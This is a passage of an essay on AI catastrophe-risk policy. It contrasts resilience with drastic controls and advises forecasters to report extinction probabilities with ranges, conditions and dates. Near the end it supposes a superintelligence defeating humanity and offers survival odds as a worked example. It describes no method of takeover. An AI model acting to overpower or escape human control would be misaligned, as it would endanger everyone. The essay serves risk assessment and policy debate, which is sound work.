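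They also say that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. This is reasonable when the people who take a risk are the ones who bear it. Véliz shares their doubts about the numbers, but she points out that most of those who would suffer from an AI disaster aren't making the decisions, and compares them with the public in the 2008 financial crisis. Building a dangerous machine may also need a justification that reasonable people can accept.

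Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means spreading defences throughout society rather than trying to stop dangerous AI at a single point. In a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that a measure needs stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They don't rule out such measures. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

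Resilience helps against many smaller dangers, such as cyberattacks, whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence. Whether it would be enough against a rival that can plan around the defences depends on how capable that rival is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*, an earlier statement of their position, warns that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI is an ordinary technology. If it isn't, drastic measures might be the only ones that work. Choosing between resilience and drastic measures therefore involves a judgement about how likely each case is, even if that judgement is unstated. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that policymakers can put some dangers in a separate category of "speculative risk". Several of its other objections are about whether superintelligence is possible and how fast it could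 arrive.

Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, is right that not knowing how to build superintelligence doesn't make it improbable, though it doesn't make it probable by 2030 either. He is replying to the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who argues that it is baseless to expect machines smarter than us by 2030 because nobody can specify the operations that would produce them. By the same reasoning, he says, nobody could ever have expected any invention before someone made it.

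Probabilities can also be useful for policy, even when the event is rare or unique, according to the Metaculus product manager Hickman (2024) in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. The EA Forum's summary of her essay says that they let people track who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they work alongside scenarios and descriptions in words. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about forecasts of progress, which can be checked, but disagree about extinction, where accountability has to come from the reasons a forecaster gives.

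### How to report a figure

A survival figure is useless without the event, the condition and the date it refers to. The Irish Times reported that an Anthropic whistleblower put the chance of all humans being killed by 2030 at more than 10%. According to the Los Angeles Times, the 10% was Hubinger's figure for the next ten years, and Coxon was the one who spoke of the end of this decade. The Irish Times combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and so reported a forecast that neither man had made.

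Modellers should give a range for each input and for the result, and say whether the headline figure is a mean or a median. They should also run the calculation with at least one other formula that fits the known cases equally well. If the answer changes a thousandfold, readers need to know that before they see the original number. Modellers should put their allowance for model error on a separate line, so that people who disagree with it can substitute their own.

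Ord and colleagues recommend testing a model on smaller, more common disasters, where people can see whether its predictions fail, and having others repeat the calculation independently. They also suggest dividing experts into a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to demonstrate the danger, with each criticising the other in turn. This exposes dangers that a reassuring model has missed, and a third team could look for ways to survive if the model is alarming.

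Finally, a forecaster should say what evidence would raise or lower the number. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains why tests for dangerous abilities were useful to both sides in the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts. The sceptics would become more worried if AI demonstrated such abilities, and the worried experts would become less worried if years of further progress produced none.

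A modeller who followed this advice might write: "If a superintelligence confronts humanity directly, with a lead equal to 2,400 Elo points, humanity's chance of surviving is between 5% and 90%. Almost all of that range comes from my assumption that between 10% and 95% of defeats would end in extinction. Switching between three versions of the Elo formula changes the result by less than half a percentage point. Evidence about what a victorious AI would do with the people it defeated would change the estimate most."
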